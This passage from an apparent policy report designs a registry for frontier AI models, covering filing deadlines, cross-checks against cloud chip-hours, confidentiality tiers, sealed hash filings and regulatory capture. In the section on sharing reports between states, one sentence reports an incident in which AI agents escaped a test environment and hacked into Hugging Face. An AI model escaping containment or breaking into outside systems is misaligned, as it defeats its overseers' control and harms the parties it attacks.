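The second deadline depends on the forecast because a notice triggered by the actual crossing could come too late to be useful. M passes 10^26 FLOP on about 9 October. If A had seven days from then, its notice could arrive on 16 October, three days after training had finished. The EU's two-week notice period likewise starts when a developer knows its model will cross the EU threshold. A should also file the actual total when training ends, since forecasts can be wrong and companies sometimes extend a run that is going well.

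The theft of a model needs the shortest reporting deadline because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and officials may have only hours to trace it. The first report could be two sentences long, with a full account a few days later. A developer should not wait until it is certain a theft occurred, because investigating a break-in can take weeks.

Sales reporting rules are easier to enforce if both the seller and the buyer have to file. If a developer reports selling a model and the buyer reports nothing, the registry operator knows to contact the buyer. No one else has a duty to report a theft or an unannounced change of plan, so those entries depend much more on the developer's honesty.

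Seven filings over about eighteen months is a light burden for a company that spends $100 million on training. The company could also confirm the whole entry twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues propose, which would catch small changes that don't trigger a filing. Each entry should name several contacts, as New York's statement does, because the person who filed it may have left by the time the model is retired.

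### Finding entries that developers never filed

Deadlines don't help when a developer hides a training run from the beginning. The operator then needs evidence from someone else, most usefully from the cloud providers that rent out chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that these companies could keep records for regulators and verify what customers do. The paper suggests that providers can count chip-hours, and can often tell whether a job was training a model or answering users without seeing the customer's code or data.

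The operator could compare the two sets of records as follows:

1. Each provider reports every customer whose use of advanced chips passes a set number of chip-hours.
2. The operator adds up the totals for each customer and its affiliates, across all providers.
3. It calculates the most training those chip-hours could have supported.
4. It subtracts the runs the customer has registered and asks about a large remainder.

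Suppose developer A registers model M's pre-training but conceals its reinforcement learning. At the speed in the European Commission's worked example, training M in full takes about 61 million chip-hours, and pre-training accounts for only 10 million of them. The operator would ask A what it did with the other 51 million.

A developer could reply that it was serving customers, and the operator might struggle to disprove it. Pre-training is easier to recognise because it keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, while user demand usually rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering users. This is a serious weakness when reinforcement learning accounts for most of a model's computation.

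The reporting level is also hard to set. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours at the Commission's assumed speed. But an H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and a developer that somehow reached the chip's full speed could finish in 14 million. A reporting level of 14 million would catch every such run on H100s at a single provider, along with many companies that train no models. A could still split M evenly among five providers, at about 12 million chip-hours each, and none of them would have to report it. The level for reporting to the operator therefore needs to be well below the amount that would prompt a question.

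Cloud records don't cover developers that own their chips, as several of the largest do. For these, the registry operator would need records of chip sales, building permits and electricity use. Fifty thousand H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts, including cooling, which a grid operator would notice. But like Epoch's satellite images, these records show a site's capacity, not how it is used. If A owned 200,000 chips and ran them all year, training M would take about 3.5% of their time, and an inspector who saw only the electricity bill would have no reason to suspect anything. Sales records also miss smuggled chips and chips that a buyer has quietly resold.

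Employees can fill some of these gaps because they know what the company is training and why. An engineer working on M's reinforcement learning knows about it without seeing chip-hour records. But if entries are confidential, the engineer may not know whether A has filed one. The operator could solve this by requiring developers to give the entry's identifier to everyone on the team, and by letting employees ask confidentially whether the identifier is valid and covers their work.

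Fear of losing a well-paid job will keep many employees quiet even where the law protects them. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar share of New York's fine for a full year without filing would be at most about $110,000, which is probably too little to risk a career for. A small team that is very loyal to the company might also produce no whistleblower. A developer that owns its chips and confines a secret training run to such a team could evade all three checks, whoever operates the registry.

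### Who could do what the journals did

Journals were effective at enforcing trial registration because researchers need publications for their careers, and journals lose almost nothing by rejecting a paper when they have plenty of others to print. Frontier developers don't depend on journals, so an AI registry would need to be enforced by institutions that control something else developers want.

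App stores are the easiest to enlist, since Apple and Google control most of what people install on their phones. In August 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect. A store can act within hours, but many people use AI through a web browser, and businesses usually connect their own software directly to a model. Some app makers may not tell the store which model their app uses. Google would also be judging its competitors' apps as well as its own.

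Insurers could check a developer's entries every year, when its liability policy comes up for renewal. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy unless the developer showed that its entries were current, and could decline to pay a claim if the developer had lied. This would be more like the recurring pressure that keeps Indian companies' identifiers from lapsing than the single check a journal makes. However, a very large developer may be able to cover its own losses, and insurers have little reason to care about a registry unless registered developers cause fewer claims.

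Hadfield prefers business buyers as gatekeepers, and they could check a model's registration whenever they sign or renew a contract. Governments could start with their own purchases, which would not require a new duty on private companies. But buyers have no influence over a model before its release.

Other developers might exert a milder pressure to file. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that report safety information should receive what others report. Details of planned training runs would go only to governments. Developers that report would therefore receive warnings about hazards, but the scheme would not help a registry much unless it required members to register their training runs.

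Among these gatekeepers, only cloud providers can refuse service before training starts. A provider could ask A for M's identifier before giving it access to 10,000 chips, and check with the registry that the identifier belonged to a current run. To stop A from reusing an old identifier, the provider would report the chip-hours billed under each one, and the registry's operator would notice if a run listed as finished was still using chips.

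A provider has a much stronger incentive than a journal to accept unregistered work. At $2 per chip-hour, training M would bring in about $121 million, and a provider that turned A away could lose that revenue to a less careful rival. Voluntary refusals are therefore unlikely to last, and a law would need to penalise any provider that knowingly rented chips for an unregistered run. The law would have to bind all the large providers at about the same time, much as the journals set a common deadline. For developers with their own data centres, a regulator would still have to be willing to fine them.

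## Who may see confidential entries

A cloud provider that checks M's identifier before renting out chips needs only a yes or no from the registry. The full entry contains much more, possibly including how Developer A trained M, which dangerous abilities A's tests found, how A guards the weights and when it plans its next training run. Rivals could use some of these details to catch up with A, and thieves could use others to steal M. If A expects the operator to leak its entry, A will write as little as the rules allow.

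Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the operator is losing entries, ignoring late ones or excusing a favoured company. The Oxford researchers could count the clinical trials that missed their reporting deadline only because anyone can download the data from ClinicalTrials.gov. If the entries had been confidential, the public would have had to rely on the government's count of how many sponsors complied.

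### Government only, or open to the public

Hadfield would make entries "confidential to the government only". She thinks legislatures can pursue public transparency through separate laws. She compares a registry to a tax office, which sees companies' private accounts even though no one has decided that the public should. A developer may also be more candid about a failed test if its rivals and critics won't read about it.

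Tax secrecy is only a partial model for a registry. A tax office can publish useful statistics without exposing anyone, because millions of people file returns. If only three companies had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a registry published their average, any two of them could combine their own figures to work out the third's. Strict secrecy laws also don't stop every leak. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for a contractor to the US tax authority, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024.

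By contrast, the text of California's law reproduced by AGORA includes the legislature's finding that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". If outsiders can see that A registered M two months late, they can ask why nobody fined A. Business customers can compare developers' test results before choosing a model. Publication can also make entries more accurate, since a group like Epoch AI could notice that a filed training total was a tenth of its own estimate and alert the regulator.

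Public checks matter less if officials check the entries well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as one in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. But when officials verify claims in private, the public still needs a way to tell whether they are doing it.

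### Four levels of access

A registry operator can decide separately who may read each field of an entry. Some fields can be public, some can be open to vetted researchers under conditions that protect the information, and some can be for the regulator alone. If a document is sealed, the developer keeps it and files only a code that can later prove what it contained. The table gives one reasonable way to sort the usual fields.

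| Field | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public | Customers and courts need to know who is responsible |
| Identifier | Public | People need it to refer to the same model |
| Training computation | Exact figure: regulator. A range, after release: public | Outsiders can check which laws apply without learning exactly how efficient the developer is |
| Data sources | Summary: public. Full list: vetted researchers | Copyright holders need to know roughly what went in, but the full mixture is valuable to rivals |
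| Test results | Summary: public. Methods and scores: vetted researchers. Hazardous details: regulator | Experts can find weak tests, but a few results would help someone build a weapon |
| Security measures | Standard the developer meets: regulator. Detailed plans: sealed | Thieves could use the plans |
| Planned runs | Regulator | Rivals could time their own runs around them |

The registry might publish a range of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for M, whose final total is 1.08 × 10^26. Readers could then tell that the American definitions cover M. Developers that withhold their totals would probably object, but outsiders can often estimate those totals to within a similar range.

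Vetting researchers takes some work, but a registry could handle test results the way the US Census Bureau handles companies' confidential records. The Bureau lets approved researchers study the records in secure rooms and checks their findings before they take anything out. New York may also need to admit auditors, since the second RAISE Act that StateScoop describes would require independent audits, and auditors need to see what a company filed to tell whether it is true.

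The EU's database of high-risk AI systems already has different levels of access. Most of it is public, but under the European Commission's *Article 71*, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see entries about systems being tested in real-world conditions, unless the provider agrees to publish them. Systems for policing and migration go into a secure section, and the rules quoted by Mishcon de Reya leave several fields out of those entries. Omitting fields protects the police better than access controls alone, because nobody can leak information that the database operator never collected, but it leaves officials with less to check.

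### Sorting information by who can use it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues, has the most detailed plan for deciding who should receive which information. It divides information into three categories. Only government would receive details of development and deployment. Information about risks and harms, and about the measures developers take against them, would also go to other participating developers and to independent experts.

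The appendices apply this to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, only government would receive the list of training data, the hardware, the location of the data centres and the known flaws in software that the developer uses. Government, other developers and the experts would all receive the results of attempts to break into the developer's systems, full reports of stolen weights, and evidence that a model can write malware or copy itself. If model M helped someone attack a hospital, developer A's report to its rivals would describe the attack but leave out M's architecture, data and training computation.

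The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. A new method of making M refuse dangerous requests is a safety measure that other developers should copy, but it may also make M a better product. Under the biology appendix, tests of general scientific ability go only to government, while tests of dangerous ability go to all three groups. A test of whether M can design a laboratory experiment could belong to either category. Registry staff would have to decide such cases one at a time.

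The paper's plan for sharing security information is probably too broad. Rivals and outside experts would receive details of developers' staff screening, encryption standards and physical access controls. They would learn something from these details, but if ten companies and twenty experts each held a copy, a thief would have thirty more places to steal it from. After a break-in, rivals could learn most of what they need from a short account of what went wrong.

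Kolt and colleagues would let the operator remove a developer's name before passing a report to other developers or experts, though readers might guess it from the tests described. Government agencies would get the name if they could protect the information, understand it and act on it impartially. Even then, a developer might send evidence of a dangerous ability to one agency and not another. For example, a biosecurity agency would see a model's biology results, and a cybersecurity agency would see its hacking results.

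A duty to report test results may also discourage developers from testing thoroughly, because a company doesn't have to report dangers it hasn't found. The paper suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part. That would remove one reason not to test, although a developer might still worry about its reputation. The protection should cover only the report, not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could escape a lawsuit over a harmful model by reporting the harm.

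### What New York and California keep secret

Both states let developers redact the documents they publish, such as the report on a new model, where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Neither state requires an official to approve the redactions, but the five-year rule at least preserves the evidence if the attorney general later sues a developer for redacting too much.

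Reports that developers send to the state have stronger protection. Public-records laws in California and New York let anyone request an agency's files, but both states exempt reports of serious safety incidents and reports on risks from internal use of models. California also exempts reports from employees.

New York's exemption does not mention the disclosure statement that puts a developer on the register. If a journalist asked for a developer's list of owners, the office would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets and for records whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position. This hardly matters for names and addresses, but if the office began to require each model's training total in the statement, the totals would depend on the general exemption too. The legislature should extend the specific exemption to the statement before the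 office adds that requirement.

The New York text also seems to contain a drafting error. The exemption covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the New York State Senate's version puts the duty to send them in section 1422. California's exemption cites the right section, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty and kept the old reference. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it.

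The two states also differ on which other officials may read the reports:

- California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list reports on internal use among those they may pass on.
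- New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may weigh the same risks but does not have to.

A report stays exempt from New York's records law after the office shares it, but that exemption can't bind a federal agency or another state, which will have its own records law. Narayan's proposal for states to exchange reports therefore needs written promises of confidentiality as well as a secure platform. States still have a strong reason to share. Narayan cites an incident in July in which OpenAI agents, mostly running an unreleased research model, escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Officials in other states could not have learned about a model like that from its developer's products.

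Both states will also publish yearly reports that combine incidents and leave out names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If New York reviewed only one incident in a year, readers could often identify the company from news coverage.

### The EU's confidentiality duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it adequately confidential.

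The deletion rule suits a registry poorly, because a registry is useful partly for its old entries. If M causes an accident in 2031, investigators will want the test results that A filed in 2027. The Commission could keep a permanent record of M's identifier, developer and training total, but delete the more sensitive documents after a few years.

The trade secret exception in the European Commission's *Article 52* may also leave gaps in the public list of models with systemic risk. A developer that used a model only internally could argue that the model's existence was a trade secret.

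Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the EU AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic facts about their systems are proprietary. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that a company should have to justify such a claim and that an authority should decide on it, recording reasons that a court can review. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case in which a woman wanted to know how an automated credit check had scored her. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company could not defeat her request just by calling the information secret, and that an authority or court had to weigh her interests against the company's.

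Margoni and King apply the same reasoning to the public summary of training data that the Act requires. They think the Commission's template gives developers too much freedom over what to describe, so a copyright holder may read the summary and still not know whether the developer used its work. Ruling on each disputed item would be slow if thousands of companies filed, but a registry of frontier models might receive only a few dozen claims a year.

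### Public numbers for secret chemicals

The US inventory of industrial chemicals lets the public know that a substance exists without revealing its exact identity. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 86,862 chemicals in its master file, of which 42,578 are in use. A manufacturer that wants to keep a chemical's exact identity confidential as a trade secret must supply a "structurally descriptive generic name", according to EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*. The public inventory lists the substance under that name and an accession number.

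If EPA approves the claim, it also gives the substance a unique identifier and attaches that identifier to other information about the substance, under its *TSCA Chemical Substances; Unique Identifier Assignment and Application Policy* (2018). A reader can then collect the documents about a chemical without learning its exact structure. Once a year EPA publishes the identifiers with each claim's expiration date. It also publishes its rulings on secrecy claims, with a summary of its reasons.

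Most confidentiality claims last ten years. For a chemical's identity, that period runs from the first claim the agency approved after 22 June 2016, whichever company made it, so a company that files later gets less time, according to National Law Review. A company can renew its claim repeatedly if it can justify doing so, according to PolicyRisk. The agency's reviews led it to move 1,109 chemicals to the public part of the inventory in a May 2024 update, according to EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*.

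A registry could list an unreleased model in the same way, with a number, the description "general-purpose language model", the note "developer withheld" and an expiry date. When A released M, the operator would add A's name, and readers could find any incident reports already published under the number. One secret chemical is hard to pick out among tens of thousands, but rivals would try to guess who developed a new entry in a list of 50 models, especially if it appeared the week after A took delivery of 10,000 chips. The operator could make guessing harder by adding new entries in batches twice a year. It should also keep entries confidential for much less than ten years, perhaps two, because few details of a model's training stay valuable for long.

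### Device trials that stay unpublished

American law requires the sponsor of a trial of a new medical device to register it at ClinicalTrials.gov. Unlike the entry for a drug trial, the public entry shows little more than the trial's number until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication. Congress allowed this delay because rivals could learn from an early entry what a company was developing and start to copy it.

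The weakness of this rule is that some devices never reach the market. If a trial goes badly and the company drops the device, the details can stay hidden indefinitely. Other companies might then repeat the same mistake on new patients.

An AI registry that published entries only on release would have the same fault. If A found that M could design a dangerous virus and decided never to release M, outsiders would never learn that a model of that size had existed. The operator could instead publish M's basic entry on release or two years after filing, whichever came first. A could apply for an extension, and the regulator could keep the hazardous test results secret for longer.

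### The chemical weapons treaty's rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) holds declarations from 193 countries about their chemical plants and sends inspectors to those plants. A country that supplies confidential information can mark it as restricted, protected or highly protected. OPCW staff may read only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave.

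Despite these secrecy rules, the treaty entitles each member to the information it needs to be confident that the others are complying, including their routine declarations, whereas under Hadfield's proposal only the national government would read an entry. An international AI registry meant to reassure rival governments would also have to let them read some of the information it holds. Countries might agree to share the location and purpose of a data centre but not a model's training methods.

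Inspected countries can also limit what inspectors see. During an inspection demanded by another member, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. An AI inspector could similarly count chips and read power meters without seeing the screens in the control room.

The remedies for a leak are much weaker. The director-general investigates alleged breaches and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the treaty the OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret worth $100 million could not recover the money from it. AI developers would probably press for a compensation fund before they sent training details to a similar body.

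### Sealed filings

Some documents are too dangerous to store centrally, but officials may later need proof of what they contained. A developer can provide it with a hash. Suppose A wants to commit itself to a plan for guarding M's weights without showing the plan to anyone:

1. On 4 April A writes the plan, *d*.
2. A's computer generates a random value, *r*, of 128 bits.
3. A joins the two and calculates h = SHA-256(r ‖ d), where ‖ means "followed by". The registry publishes *h* with the date.
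4. In February thieves take the weights. A gives *r* and *d* to investigators.
5. The investigators repeat the calculation. If they get *h*, then *d* is the plan A wrote in April.

If A had added a stricter rule to the plan after the theft, the result would not match. While the plan is sealed, the random value stops outsiders from testing guesses at it, because they would also have to guess which of 2^128 possible values A had used. At 10^21 guesses a second, roughly the speed of the Bitcoin network, trying them all would take about 11 billion years.

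A matching hash does not prove that the plan was good, that anything in it was true, that A followed it or that A had only one plan. A could seal a strict plan and a lax one on the same day, then open whichever suited it. The operator can prevent this by accepting only one seal for each document the rules require and listing every seal under M's identifier. A might also refuse to open an embarrassing seal and say it had lost *r*. The law should treat that as a failure to file.

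The date is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. An operator that wanted to help A could replace *h* on its own website and backdate the new one. Newspapers, other registries or researchers could expose the change if they had kept copies of the published list. Publishing the hashes of ordinary confidential entries would also stop the operator from quietly rewriting one after an accident.

However, officials learn nothing from a sealed record until A opens it. A sealed forecast of the next training run would give a government no warning of the run. Sealing therefore suits records that matter mainly after something has gone wrong.

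### The registry as a target

In January 2024 intruders broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system in which CISA had collected security information from American chemical facilities. They got in through an Ivanti remote-access device, four days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to guard against flaws in the same product line. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that data had been taken, but it warned facilities that the intruders might have reached their vulnerability assessments, their security plans and the personal details of people the facilities had vetted. The breach may have affected more than 100,000 people.

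The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, so CISA was holding sensitive files for rules it could no longer enforce. A duty to delete data, like the EU's, might have reduced the danger, although CISA could have argued that Congress might soon revive the programme and that it would then need the files.

International bodies are targets too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. A register of the coming year's frontier training runs would attract at least as much interest. AI also makes such attacks easier. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

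A registry of frontier models might hold fifty entries of 20 pages each, which would fit on one computer that never connects to the internet. A developer could encrypt its filing so that only that computer could decrypt it, then send it through an ordinary website. Hackers who took over the website would get only files they could not read and information that was already public. Staff would have to read the entries in a secure room, which would be inconvenient but would make it easy to log who had read what. The operator should never hold a model's weights, because thieves would gain far more from them than from any description of the model.

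This protection weakens each time the operator sends a copy elsewhere. If New York shared A's risk summaries with ten agencies, the summaries would be only as safe as the least careful agency kept them. Agencies could instead send a cleared official to read the file, or ask the operator a specific question, such as whether any registered model had passed a certain test.

### How the four operators compare

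| Operator | Keeping secrets | Legal protection | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can vet staff and hold classified files, but other agencies may want them | Strong if a statute exempts entries from records requests | Courts, legislators and official auditors |
| Nonprofit | Small staff with one purpose, but no security clearances by default | Depends on contracts and whatever the statute adds | Few, unless the overseer requires them |
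| Industry consortium | Rivals govern the people who hold the entries | Similar to a nonprofit, with more risk from antitrust suits | Fewest, since members may prefer silence |
| International body | Staff come from rival governments | Immune from most lawsuits, including those of companies it harms | Member governments, but rarely the public |

A government agency has the best claim to see the most sensitive fields. A US federal employee who leaks a trade secret can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year, whereas a nonprofit would mostly have to sue the leaker for breach of contract. A statute could extend criminal penalties to a nonprofit's staff, and governments could give them security clearances, but the nonprofit would lose some of its independence as a result.

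Public-records laws usually don't cover private bodies, so a nonprofit or consortium can keep entries from journalists without a special exemption. For the same reason, a journalist who suspects that the operator has excused a friendly developer has no right to see the operator's correspondence. A court could still order a private body to disclose its files. For example, the chatbot subscribers who sued four developers in September could ask a judge to make a consortium hand over its members' training plans. The judge might limit who could read them, but would probably allow the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts to.

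The overseer can make any of the four easier to check without making the entries public. It could require the operator to publish how many entries it holds, how many are late, how many secrecy claims it has granted and refused, and which other agencies have received copies. Each year, an outside auditor could compare a random sample of entries with developers' records and publish the number of errors. If the registry held only 50 entries, the auditor could check them all.

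## Who could gain undue control of the registry

Suppose the auditor finds that the operator has excused Developer A's late filings three years in a row. The staff may be careless. Or they may hope to work for A, depend on A for part of their salaries, or have had a call from a politician who favors A. The last three explanations all point to capture, but each needs a different remedy.

Under the definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), industry has captured a policy if the policy goes against the public interest and industry influence helped cause it. If a company argues publicly that the 10^26 threshold is too low, and the agency weighs the argument and raises the threshold for good reasons, the company has influenced policy without capturing it. Officials often need such arguments because companies know things about the technology that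 officials don't. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would be of little use to an overseer because it also covers the company's public argument.

Political capture occurs when politicians or officials use the registry for purposes the law did not give it. For example, an official might delay a company's registration because its chief executive criticised the governor. It is not capture for a new governor to raise the threshold through the normal procedure, even if the change is unwise. A practical test for both kinds of capture is whether the operator would have treated another company the same way on the same facts. This test does not cover rules that favour the whole industry. For those, the overseer has to decide what the public interest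 is, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Businesses other than AI companies also have a motive to seek control of the registry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and other established groups, which might press a central regulator to obstruct the technology.

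### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They promised anonymity and did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most of the experts were American academics or think-tank staff. Two had worked for Congress, and four interviews were with people in the EU or Britain. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

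The table lists the channels that experts named most often, with an example of how each might work at a registry.

| Channel | Interviews | Possible form at a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Developers propose what the form should ask |
| Advocacy | 13 | Developers meet officials privately about the threshold |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Developers fund the researchers whom the operator consults |
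| Information management | 9 | Developers disclose favourable test results and withhold others |
| Status | 7 | Staff defer to well-known engineers and executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles present registration as a burden |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic form of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors, and one of them considered it irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. If the majority is right, a registry's overseer should worry more about exemptions and unenforced deadlines than about burdensome reporting requirements.

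The counts show which channels experts mentioned, not how often those channels work. The sample was small and not random, and the United States, the EU and Britain were not then enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. None of the experts thought companies were trying to shape the institutions that would govern them at the time. That may have changed, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own standards body. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and analyses 100 news articles. Its evidence is more recent but limited to what reporters found out.

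### Definitions, expertise and jobs

One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open-source models. Companies could weaken a registry in similar ways. If a technical committee changed "training computation" to "pre-training computation", M's total would fall from 1.08 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and M would no longer count as a frontier model in New York or California. A's engineers could reasonably defend the change by saying that the computation for reinforcement learning is harder to measure, and few outsiders would notice it. The overseer could make such changes more visible by requiring the operator to publish, with each proposed definition, the number of registered models it would exclude.

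The operator also needs staff who understand the answers developers give. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel warns that regulators who get all their knowledge from companies invite "informational capture". Borrowing staff from developers would help, but they would usually expect to return to those companies.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues shows how closely connected the field is. Of its 13 writers and five advisers, six now work elsewhere, according to its footnotes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, is at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen left the University of Oxford for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The other three went to a philanthropic funder or a research institute.

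These moves suggest that the same few people will design registries, run them and fill in the forms. They do not show that anyone softened a recommendation to please a future employer. The report recommends that California strengthen its checks on developers, and its footnotes don't give the dates of any job offers. Chen's move probably gave the state expertise that it would otherwise have struggled to hire. A rule that excluded anyone with ties to a developer would leave the operator with very few candidates.

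A narrower rule would bar staff from handling a former employer's entries for two years, and from joining a developer for a year after reading that developer's confidential entries. The second restriction would cost money, because good candidates might refuse the job unless the operator paid them during the waiting year. Wei and colleagues' experts disagreed about how much such job moves matter at present. One expected the moves to become more common once governments adopt rules, because companies will want to hire the people who wrote those rules.

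### What a levy allows registrants to demand

New York's levy on registrants could divide the office's costs equally or by revenue. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five developers have registered, with revenues of $40, $30, $20, $6 and $4 billion. The table shows both methods before and after the largest developer leaves the state.

| Revenue | Equal shares | After the largest leaves | Shares by revenue | After the largest leaves |
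|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $1.00 million | – | $2.00 million | – |
| $30 billion | $1.00 million | $1.25 million | $1.50 million | $2.50 million |
| $20 billion | $1.00 million | $1.25 million | $1.00 million | $1.67 million |
| $6 billion | $1.00 million | $1.25 million | $0.30 million | $0.50 million |
| $4 billion | $1.00 million | $1.25 million | $0.20 million | $0.33 million |

The office's budget stays the same, because the New York State Senate's text lets the department recover all its direct and indirect costs. The other four companies pay 25% or 67% more, so they share a reason to ask legislators for a cheaper office. If the largest company left before paying, the office could be up to $2 million short until it sent new bills, so it would need a reserve.

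This gives registrants little influence, because $2.5 million is less than 0.01% of $30 billion and no company would give up its customers in New York to avoid paying it. A levy becomes dangerous when a company can switch to a different regulator. Before the bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its fees supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of the US Office of Thrift Supervision, and banks could switch to another federal supervisor by changing their charter. Senate investigators later found that the office had repeatedly identified serious problems at the bank and done little about them. A voluntary consortium has the same weakness. If the largest of the five companies left, the consortium would lose 40% of its budget, so that company could ask for favours in return for staying.

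With yearly appropriations, the pressure comes from the legislature instead, which can remove the whole budget in a single vote. CVE's dependence on one government funder carried a similar risk. New York's levy only partly avoids this, because the state constitution requires the legislature to appropriate money before an agency can spend it. The office could collect $5 million and not be allowed to spend all of it.

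### AFRINIC and its litigious member

A registrant can also gain power over an operator by suing it. AFRINIC is the nonprofit that distributes internet addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, across Africa. It is legally a private company in Mauritius. According to *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), it therefore has to follow Mauritian company law and has no international immunity.

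Addresses of the older type are scarce, and companies now trade them. Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the entrepreneur Lu Heng, received millions of these addresses from AFRINIC. When AFRINIC accused it of misusing them and tried to take them back, Cloud Innovation sued. The lawsuits froze AFRINIC's bank account and stopped it from making policy or holding elections, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025). By 2022 AFRINIC had no functioning board.

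In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius placed AFRINIC in receivership, and an election was expected within six months (Ndungu, 2023, *Africa’s Regional Internet Registry, AfriNIC, Under Receivership*). The election took far longer. Cloud Innovation defeated an attempt to remove the receiver, partly by arguing that AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director, according to a note from the London barristers Wilberforce Chambers. AFRINIC needed an election to leave receivership, but disputes kept delaying it.

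A second receiver held a vote in June 2025, then annulled it after complaints. The court set a new deadline of 30 September, and Cloud Innovation meanwhile applied to have AFRINIC wound up, according to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) from ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers. The rerun produced a board, but the disputes continued. *Africa's internet gatekeeper battles litigation siege as recovery falters* (2026) counted more than 25 cases that Cloud Innovation had filed. On 14 May 2026 the court issued an interim order against the company over a publication that, according to AFRINIC (2026), falsely claimed the court had authorised the leasing of its addresses. In June BTW Media, an outlet that favours Cloud Innovation, reported a court motion alleging nine procedural violations in the rerun.

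Cloud Innovation says that AFRINIC enforced its policies selectively and punitively, and the Internet Governance Project also mentions corruption inside the registry. Members need some way to challenge a bad operator, so lawsuits should remain possible. The problem was that a dispute over one member's addresses could stop AFRINIC from governing itself for years.

Developers would have less reason to fight over model identifiers, which are free and unlimited. But if businesses could use only registered models, a registration might be worth billions of dollars, and its holder would have good reason to fight a suspension by every legal means. A nonprofit operator should therefore not let registrants elect its board. The registry's statute could limit court orders to the disputed entry unless a judge found a wider fault. The overseer should be able to pay the staff directly, because a court can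 freeze the operator's money, including any cash reserve.

### The attempted sale of .org

Investors can take control of a nonprofit operator by buying it. In 2002 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, held a competition to run .org, the address ending that many charities use. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, won and set up the Public Interest Registry to do the work. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*.

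The .org registry would have become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay, almost four times its 2018 revenue of nearly $95 million. The loan would have helped pay the Internet Society, without benefiting .org's users. The Internet Society had never paid to acquire the business, which its nonprofit subsidiary had built up.

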